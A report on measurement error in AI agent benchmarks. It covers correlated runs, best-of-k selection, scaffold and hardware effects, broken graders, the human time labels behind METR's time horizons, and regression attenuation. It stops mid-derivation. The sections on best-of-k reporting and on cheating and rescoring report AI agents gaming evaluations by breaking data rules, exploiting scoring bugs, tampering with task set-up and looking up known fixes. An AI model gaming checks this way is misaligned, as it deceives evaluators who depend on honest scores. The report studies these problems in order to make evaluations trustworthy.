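The formula assumes that a model's runs on the same task are independent once you account for the task's difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that runs launched together may share infrastructure or use settings that make their outputs almost identical. If the correlation between runs is ρ, K runs are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.2, six runs are equivalent to three independent runs, and adding more runs can't raise that number above five.

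For a single model's score, the loss is small because most of the error comes from the tasks. In the 14-task example with six runs, a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard error from 11.4 points to 11.8. When two identical models are compared, the same correlation raises the standard error of the difference more, from 4.5 points to 6.3.

A fault that affects many tasks at once is more serious. If a model's server works badly during a test, success rates may fall across the whole suite, and adding more tasks in the same session won't average out the error. Spreading the runs over several days would reduce the error.

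Zhao tested for correlation between runs in METR's data by grouping those that started close together. If those runs were correlated, two from the same group would both succeed more often than two from different groups. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 on METR's current suite, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. At the top of that interval, six runs would still give about as much information as four independent runs. However, the test is weak, and in simulations it detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

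### Reporting the best of several runs

Averaging repeats leaves the expected score unchanged, but reporting only the highest score raises it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five repeats is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. At the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, reporting the best score would add 1.7 points with five repeats and 2.3 points with ten. On AIME'24, where the standard deviation was 5.7 points, reporting the best of five would add 6.6 points. *Accelerate Bench* avoids this bias by reporting the median run for each task.

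Another way to use several runs is to count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. This measure, called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, is legitimate when a user could try several times and recognise a correct answer, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt score. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

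Choosing the best run can also select for cheating. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. After the researchers removed them, keeping the best of three attempts did produce a better program. They chose the winner on one set of flights and measured it on another, so the improvement wasn't just luck.

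METR fits its success curves to all of a model's valid runs, so its time horizons don't have this upward bias. Trends based on developers' published scores may have it. If developers choose from more repeat runs for newer models than they did for older ones, the bias grows over time and makes progress look faster than it is.

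## How much of a score comes from the software and settings around the model?

To test a model, an evaluator has to choose a scaffold and its tools, token and time limits, how much the model reasons before answering, the computers that run the tasks, the company that serves the model, and a grader (the program or second model that marks the results). Changing the scaffold alone can move a model's score on a coding benchmark by 10 points or more. Repeating the test with the same settings won't reveal errors caused by these choices, because they affect every run.

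Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four widely used programs for running it and found that they word the prompt differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with the model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could produce with so few questions. Software and settings matter much more when the model works as an agent.

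### Changing the scaffold

Epoch reports that switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Token use can differ even more than accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two scaffolds in which Opus 4.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, were 5.7 points apart, while one used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

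Small studies can mistake chance for a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% across the scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. Stronger evidence for a scaffold effect is that the same scaffold came last for all three models. If scaffolds made no difference, that would happen only about one time in 16.

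*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much larger test, with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in passes and fails, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold effect is larger than these percentages suggest. At a success rate of 50%, a single result has a variance of 0.25, so 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% corresponds to 8.2 points between models. The scaffold effect was also uneven, with one model, Inkling, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

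Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found nearly the opposite in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests 18 models on several agent benchmarks. After they controlled for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. The leaderboard's scaffolds differ more from each other, since most comparisons pair a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Controlling for price probably also removes some of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more.

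Gundlach and colleagues also found that switching to the specialised scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others' on GAIA, the test for general assistants, but helped every model on ScienceAgentBench. Where the effect varies between models, as on GAIA, their ranking depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower one is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58).

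### Scaffolds and token limits on METR's suite

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds a discussion before each action, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Critics suspected that models would do much better in commercial coding tools, so in February 2026 a METR researcher tested two models in the tools their developers had optimised for them.

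METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but METR could easily have missed a moderate effect because its intervals are wide.

One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that people normally supervise these tools as they work, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no one was there to reply.

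The token limit, which was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, could also have lowered the scores of scaffolds that use more tokens. The researcher checked this by recalculating the scores at lower limits, counting every run unfinished at that point as a failure. If scores level off well before the real limit, a higher one probably wouldn't raise them. Opus 4.5's scores in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, so the researcher repeated the test with a limit of 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

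This result may not carry over to other scaffolds or models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so a limit that is high enough for the first could be too low for the second.

### Machines and providers

An agent installs software and runs programs, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six machine-resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the benchmark's recommended resources and shut the task down if it exceeded them even briefly. The loosest setting had no cap, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher than the strictest setting's, a statistically significant difference.

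Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising the cap to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut those failures by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages, which uses up all the memory under a tight cap. Others write the mathematics from scratch, so a tight cap favours them.

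The effect is smaller when tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic also varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Epoch tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and others refused requests after receiving too many. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach Amazon's service correctly, so gpt-oss performed equally well at its low, medium and high settings. Epoch also notes that the AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own software interface and the standard one.

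Epoch found that providers made more errors with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones such as Qwen3. Providers usually fix these errors over time, so a score measured soon after release may understate a new model's ability.

### Broken tasks and wrong marks

A faulty task or grader can reject correct work on every run. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped using it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly might score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near a ceiling like this, progress appears to slow even if models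 are improving as fast as before.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found that it had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them, while experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

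These faults can lower scores, because some tests require details missing from the instructions, or raise them, because other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

The usual correction for faulty benchmark problems is to rescale scores so that the highest achievable one becomes 100%. Epoch AI does this with the first version of FrontierMath, which had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. Dividing by 0.57 turns a score of 40% into 70%. The correction is right if models always fail the faulty problems, but it overestimates their ability if they sometimes pass them.

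A patch can also pass its tests but be unacceptable to the people who would use it. METR (2026) hired four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### Cheating and rescoring

Some models pass tasks by exploiting the grader or looking up the answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or tampering with the task set-up. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, so the original fix is often online or in the project's later history. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor hid the later history and restricted internet access, the model's score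 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The tasks that Opus 4.8 Max solved by looking up the fix made up about 55 points of its original score, but its score fell by only 14 points. It could therefore probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the cheating had also distorted the gap between the two models.

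METR tries to catch cheating before it calculates a time horizon. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change any scores. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens and restarts runs when the test software breaks. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

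Rescoring can also turn fails into passes. In the February scaffold comparison, the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher found these errors by examining tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds. Checking only those tasks could have biased the comparison towards the commercial tools, but they still didn't outperform METR's scaffolds.

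METR corrects the tasks less often. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to pass by cheating. This affected about a third of the original suite, so the earlier horizons probably contained some grading error that more runs could not have reduced.

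### When the set-up improves over time

The difference between set-up error and chance can be written as

log H_measured = log H + s + e

where H is the horizon the model would have with a reference set-up, s is the effect of using a different one, and e is random error. More runs reduce part of e but leave s unchanged. An s shared by every model is a level error. If newer models get better scaffolds or larger budgets than older ones did, s rises with release date and progress looks faster than the models' own improvement.

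Scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show how large this effect can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold and 49.0% with a version that had extra tools. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% with the extra tools. That is about 40 points above Sonnet's first score, but only about 24 of those points came from the better model, and the rest came from the tools.

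The same survey suggests that scaffolds may now matter less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 20 points across scaffolds, from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 varied by only 4.4. The survey compares fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which probably explains part of the difference. But if weaker models depend more on their scaffolds, poor early scaffolds would have lowered the start of the trend and made it too steep.

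An evaluator can also create a false jump in scores by upgrading its own set-up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that a February 2026 upgrade of the scaffold, test environment and token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch retested only key models, and its default chart leaves out results from before the upgrade.

In METR's early measurements, most models used the same scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR's new evaluation software lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks but raised that of the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 34%, so the change could have made the trend steeper. The horizon of Opus 4.5, which was newer still, fell by 7%, so the effect didn't simply follow release date. When METR ran three models on the enlarged task suite with both versions of the software, each model's two horizons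 were nearly identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example).

Retesting an older model with a newer set-up separates gains due to the set-up from gains due to the model. In an invented example, a model from January 2025 has a horizon of 60 minutes and one from January 2026 has a horizon of 197 minutes, each measured with the set-up of its time. The horizon has grown by a factor of 3.28, which corresponds to a doubling time of seven months. The evaluator then retests the older model with the 2026 set-up and gets 66 minutes. The change in set-up therefore added 10% over the year, and the newer model accounts for the remaining factor of 2.98 (197/66).

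Because the two factors multiply, their doublings add:

1/D_model = 1/D_measured − log2(1.10)

with the doubling times D in years. The measured trend has 1.71 doublings a year, and the set-up contributes 0.14 of them. The remaining 1.58 give a doubling time of 7.6 months for the models alone. If the measured doubling time is 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, the same correction raises it only to about 3.75 months.

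Set-up gains would have to be much larger to substantially change the estimated doubling time. If set-up gains alone doubled time horizons every two years, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to 9.9 months for the models alone, and a measured 3.6 months would correspond to 4.2.

The calculation assumes that the new set-up helps both models equally. The evaluator can test this by also running the newer model with the old set-up. If its horizon is then 190 minutes, the gain from the model itself is a factor of 3.17 with the old set-up and 2.98 with the new one, so the answer depends on the set-up. The evaluator also has to retest older models before developers withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available.

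Whether a forecaster should remove the 10% depends on where it came from and what the forecast is about. Better scaffolds make AI systems more useful, so if scaffolds are likely to keep improving, a forecast of what those systems will do should include the gains from them. A gain from fixing a faulty grader or raising a tight token limit happens once, so a forecast that assumes it will continue would give too early a date.

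### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tests every model in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that offers only a command line. CAIS says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it does this to compare models fairly. Epoch agrees that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. But Epoch thinks evaluators need to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result when measuring maximum ability.

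Testing every model in the same scaffold can favour one developer. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

Choosing each model's scaffold on separate tasks, as METR does, reduces the bias that comes from picking the highest of several scores. But the trend will still be too steep if evaluators spend more time finding a good scaffold for new models than for old ones.

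A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do can use both approaches. Testing old and new models in the same few scaffolds gives a better estimate of how fast the models themselves are improving, and the newest model's score in its best scaffold gives a better starting point for the forecast.

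## How reliable are the human times used to label task length?

A model's time horizon depends on the task-length labels as much as on the model's own results, and the labels are rough. METR's measurements suggest that, 80% of the time, one person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and an estimate made without timing anyone is within a factor of about four. METR also had to choose whom to time, how to pay them and which attempts to count, and those choices can make the labels consistently too long or too short.

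"True length" here means the geometric mean time METR would get from a very large number of successful attempts by people like its baseliners, not the time a specialist or long-standing employee would need.

### How METR labels a task

On HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same software environment as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, such as using banned AI tools. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts at 97 HCAST tasks and kept 286 successful ones, or roughly three per task.

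METR handled the other two parts of the suite differently. For the "software atomic actions", it collected 236 timed runs and dropped the five tasks that more than one person had failed. On RE-Bench, baseliners had to get the best result they could rather than finish quickly, so the eight-hour labels give the intended length of the work, not a measured completion time.

When METR has no usable baseline, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR has also used the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Estimates made up 21 of the 169 labels (12%) in the original suite and make up 29% in the current one. METR timed people on all 66 of the shortest tasks. Among the other tasks in the current suite, about 41% of the labels don't come from ordinary baselines.

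### How noisy the labels are

In March 2026, METR measured the random error in its labels. It assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor:

log(recorded time) = log(true length) + e

where e follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation for every task. From the tasks with several successful baselines, METR put that standard deviation at 0.78. Taking the geometric mean of n times is the same as averaging their logarithms, so the standard deviation of the label's error is 0.78/√n.

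METR measured the error in estimates using tasks that were estimated before they had successful baselines. The error in the natural logarithm of task length had a standard deviation (SD) of 1.05. An error in the logarithm multiplies or divides the label, so 80% of labels fall within a factor of exp(1.28 × SD) of the true length, and 95% within exp(1.96 × SD).

| Source of the label | Standard deviation of log error | 80% within a factor of | 95% within a factor of |
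|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

Suppose a task's true length is four hours. A label based on one baseline has an 80% chance of falling between 1.5 and 11 hours. With four baselines, that range narrows to 2.4 to 6.6 hours. With an estimate instead of a baseline, it widens to 1 to 15 hours. One baseline gives about as much information as two independent estimates.

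The error figure for estimates could be too high because the baselines METR compared them against also contain error. If METR didn't subtract that error, and each task had two baselines, the standard deviation of the estimates' own error would be about 0.89. The figure could also be too low because the comparison covers only tasks that somebody had finished. METR mostly relies on estimates for tasks that nobody has finished or tried, and those are probably harder to judge.

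The calculation for several baselines assumes that their errors are independent, which is only partly true. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, that the times for many of the tasks came from the same people. HCAST had 140 baseliners and 563 attempts, or about four each, so one slow person can lengthen several labels.

This spread matters less for the suite as a whole than for single tasks. Even if all of the 0.78 came from some people being generally faster than others, the average of 140 people's log times would have a standard error of 0.78/√140, or about 7%. The average is therefore fairly precise for this pool of people, and the larger question is whether METR chose the right people and timed them properly.

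### Discarding failed attempts

Leaving out failed attempts tends to make METR's labels too short. If someone gives up after eight hours, the attempt suggests that they would have needed longer, but it doesn't show how much longer, so statisticians call the time censored.

In a hypothetical example, two baseliners finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method takes the geometric mean of only the two successful times, which gives a label of 2 hours 50 minutes. Counting the third attempt as a success at 8 hours would raise the label to 4 hours, and even that is too low if the person would have needed more than 8 hours to finish.

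Survival analysis, a set of methods for censored data, can make better use of the third attempt. It estimates the task length that makes all three observations most probable: one person finishing at 2 hours, one at 4, and one still unfinished at 8. With METR's standard deviation of 0.78, that length is about 4 hours 40 minutes, 65% more than METR's method gives.

METR accepts that survival analysis would lengthen its labels. It left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. METR had encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and reviewers saw some give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. If someone misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after half an hour, that attempt also reveals little about how long the task takes.

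How to treat failed attempts depends partly on what the label should represent. The HCAST paper, which Witkin quotes, notes that people at work mostly attempt tasks they are very likely to complete. If the label should give the time needed by someone suited to the job, METR should ignore failures by people with the wrong skills but count failures by suitable people who ran out of time. METR's data contain both kinds, so the best label is probably somewhere between the two methods' results. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

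The bias is probably larger for long tasks, because people have more time to lose patience and more reason to stop.

### Geometric or arithmetic mean

METR's use of the geometric mean gives shorter labels than an ordinary average would. METR puts the difference at about 25%, which agrees with its measurement of the noise. If log times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the arithmetic mean of n times exceeds their geometric mean by an average factor of

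exp(σ²(1 − 1/n)/2)

With σ at 0.78, the factor is 1.16 for two baselines and 1.26 for four.

The geometric and arithmetic means are both valid, but for different purposes. The geometric mean estimates the time that half of baseliners would beat, so it suits questions about how long a typical person takes. The arithmetic mean is more useful to an employer who pays for every hour, because a few very slow attempts can add a lot to the bill.

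Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the labels of many short and medium tasks but leave most of the longest ones unchanged. A task with one baseline would keep its label, since both averages of a single number are the same, and so would a task whose label is an estimate.

### Skill and context

Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. According to Witkin, the HCAST team recruited the baseliners mainly through METR employees' professional networks. They may be faster than the average engineer, which would make the labels too short for average engineers. But METR expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than the baseliners, which would make the labels too long for top engineers.

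METR thinks its labels probably overstate how long an expert takes, because baseliners have much less context than someone who does similar work every day. For example, baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers did on METR's own code. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

METR staff also watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time, and Witkin quotes their findings at length. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic).

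A fixed amount of reading time distorts the labels of short tasks most. If five minutes of a ten-minute baseline are spent reading instructions, the label is twice as long as the work. The same five minutes would add about 2% to a four-hour task. Lack of background knowledge may distort the labels of long tasks most, since someone new to a large program can lose hours that its maintainer wouldn't. The labels probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need for both short and long tasks, but not necessarily by the same factor.

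### Paying by the hour

Witkin also argues that METR's pay scheme encouraged people to work slowly. HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed the task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

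Hourly pay could reward slow work even when there is a speed bonus. In a hypothetical case, three people, each earning $80 an hour, attempt a task that takes four hours on average, so the speed bonus is $320. One of them could finish in four hours but takes five, which adds $80 in wages. Given the spread in times that METR measured, that person's chance of beating both of the others falls from about 25% to 15%. This lowers the expected bonus by about $32, so working slowly earns about $48 more on average.

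That result holds only if the baseliner has no better use for the extra hour. If they could start another task instead, they would earn the same wage plus a chance at further bonuses, so finishing promptly would pay more. Hourly pay probably made some labels too long, but Witkin doesn't estimate by how much, and the effect is unlikely to be as large as that of missing context.

### Giving harder tasks to stronger people

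Kwa and colleagues tried to match baseliners to suitable tasks, but they doubt that the matching was perfect. If harder tasks went to stronger baseliners, the labels for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Suppose the baseliners on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-hour tasks. The one-hour group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks, so those tasks would be 16 times as long as the shorter ones, rather than eight times as the labels suggest.

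This would make recent progress look slower than it was, because the newest models' horizons depend most on long tasks. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias the reanalysis could not test, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If METR released anonymous codes showing who made each baseline, analysts could check whether the people who set the times for long tasks were also unusually fast on shorter tasks that others also did.

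### The longest tasks

When METR released the current suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. The other 26 labels, or 84%, were estimates. METR acknowledged in its January note that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025, a point it credited to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

Cost is an obvious obstacle to timing more long tasks. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines in their study, totaling 2,529 hours. Four attempts at one 167-hour task, the one-month milestone, would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of that total. At HCAST's rates, wages would be $33,000 to $67,000 before bonuses, and some attempts would probably fail.

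METR thinks that most of its longest tasks are labeled as taking longer than they really do. A task labeled 30 hours may really take that long, or it may be a shorter task whose length someone overestimated. Shorter tasks are more common, so there are more chances for such overestimates, even if the people making the estimates don't generally tend to guess high.

The suite that METR introduced in November 2026 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", which suggests that the new labels combine estimates with timed attempts. The more these labels depend on estimates, the more the reported 27-hour horizon depends on the estimators' judgment.

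### Are the baselines good enough?

Witkin concludes that the baselines are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. METR did not comment to Transformer before the critique appeared, but its publications address most of Witkin's points. METR agrees that baselines are few and noisy, that its baseliners lack context, and that different conventions could change time horizons by more than 25%. It defends its choices as reasonable and says that applying them consistently mattered most.

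The main disagreement is about the trend. If all the labels were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change, but Witkin argues that they probably aren't. Specialists might do long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, but they can't save much time on tasks that take seconds. Correct labels would then span a narrower range, and progress would be slower than METR reports.

METR answers that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. A rough calculation mostly supports this. If specialists would be five times faster on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, with the difference growing steadily in between, the true lengths would span a factor of 2,000 (11 doublings) instead of 10,000 (13.3 doublings). The doubling time would then be about 21% longer, rising from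 the original 212 days to about 257.

This defence is weaker for the last year or two of the trend, which covers fewer doublings and depends more on estimated labels. An error that changes abruptly where the labels switch from measured to estimated times could noticeably alter the apparent recent pace, even if it hardly affected the trend since 2019.

Witkin is right that METR calculates its published intervals as if the labels were exact, and that the error in a single label is large. METR's later measurement implies that a label based on three baselines has a 95% range of a factor of 2.4 either way. But Witkin goes too far in saying that nobody could calculate proper intervals because the same people timed several tasks, since clustered standard errors exist for such data. They would show how much the labels might vary within METR's pool, but they can't correct for a pool that doesn't represent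 the wider profession.

The criticism is therefore strongest against treating a time horizon as the length of job a model could take over from an experienced employee. It is a much weaker argument that the long-run growth in horizons is not real.

### How other benchmarks label length

Many other benchmarks have no timed attempts. SWE-bench Verified uses annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed their own contractors on some of the tasks, they found that the annotators had underestimated the easiest ones by the most. Labels that are too short on easy tasks lower the measured horizons of weaker models, which makes progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why SWE-bench Verified gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

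Some benchmarks sort tasks only into broad groups. For these, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from results such as LiveCodeBench's separate scores for easy, medium and hard programming problems. It also checked whether the time labels were informative enough to use, and left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. Such a weak relationship could mean that the labels are poor, or that human time has little to do with what makes those tasks hard for AI.

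Payment is another possible substitute for time. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with models' success, and the METR researcher who discusses the result has no explanation for it.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate how long each task in a machine-learning benchmark would take a median AI researcher working without AI help. METR instead times experienced contractors, and those who attempted RE-Bench could use language models. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model would get a shorter time horizon if tasks were labelled with their times rather than those of people working alone. An "eight-hour task" on one benchmark may therefore be considerably longer or shorter than an "eight-hour task" on another, even if neither label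 contains random error.

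## What does error in task lengths do to a model's success curve and time horizon?

Random error in the task-length labels makes a model's success curve flatter than it should be. Some kinds of error also make long 50% time horizons look longer and short ones look shorter. Several other things can flatten the curve too, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the labels are bad.

### Classical error in a straight line

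The effect is easiest to derive for a straight line. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a quantity X:

Y = α + βX + ε

where ε is random variation unrelated to X. An analyst who can't observe X uses a recorded value W = X + U instead. The error U averages zero and is unrelated to X and ε. This is classical error, and it makes the recorded values more spread out than the true ones.

Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of Y and W divided by the variance of W. The error has nothing to do with Y, so Cov(Y, W) is the same as Cov(Y, X), which is β Var(X). But the error does add to the variance of W, which becomes Var(X) + Var(U). In a large sample, the fitted slope is therefore

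β Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(U)) = λβ

Here λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the recorded values that comes from variance in the true ones. Any error makes λ less than 1, so the fitted line is too flat, which statisticians call attenuation. More data of the same quality doesn't help, because the estimate converges to λβ, not β.

In a short course on the subject, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) simulate 50 points with a true slope of 1 and measurement error in X that has the same variance as X. λ is therefore 0.5, and the expected slope is half the true slope. Error in X usually also biases the slopes of any other explanatory variables in the regression (*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, 2025).

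The bias can be large in real data. Muff, Riebler and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, estimated how inbreeding affects population growth in Alpine ibex. The estimated slope was −0.91 when they ignored the error in their inbreeding measure and −1.84 when they allowed for it, though both values were very uncertain.

### Berkson error

In Berkson error, the true value X scatters around the recorded value W, so X = W + U, where the error U is unrelated to W. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of researchers who assign everyone in a group the same value. Muff and colleagues describe a seedling experiment in which botanists set three target light levels for 15 shadehouses, but the actual light in each house differed somewhat from its target.

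This kind of error doesn't bias the slope of a straight line, though it scatters the points more widely around the line. Cov(Y, W) is now β Cov(W + U, W), which equals β Var(W), and dividing by Var(W) gives β.

METR's labels probably contain both kinds of error. Baseliners' times vary around a task's true length, which is classical error. The five RE-Bench problems are all labeled "eight hours" although their true lengths presumably differ, which is closer to Berkson error.

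The error in experts' estimates could be classical or Berkson. If an expert's estimate is the true length plus a random mistake, the error is classical. If the expert gives the average length of tasks that fit the description, true lengths scatter around the estimate and the error is Berkson. METR could check which it is with the tasks it estimated first and timed later. If tasks estimated at ten hours took ten hours on average, the error would be Berkson. If they usually took less, it would be at least partly classical. METR thinks most of its longest labels are too long, which fits classical error.

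### From the line to the success curve

A success curve isn't a straight line, so these results don't apply to it exactly. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that there is no exact formula for the bias in a logistic fit. Multiplying by λ is roughly right if the error is small or the effect of X is modest.

A fuller approximation replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve Φ, which has almost the same shape: σ(z) ≈ Φ(z/1.7). It also assumes that true log lengths and errors both follow bell curves. Let X be the logarithm of a task's true length, W the logarithm of its label, and μ the suite's average log length. Among tasks with the same label, the true log lengths have a mean m and a variance v:

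- With classical error, m = μ + λ(W − μ) and v = λ Var(U).
- With Berkson error, m = W and v = Var(U).

Averaging the success curve over that spread gives another curve of the same shape:

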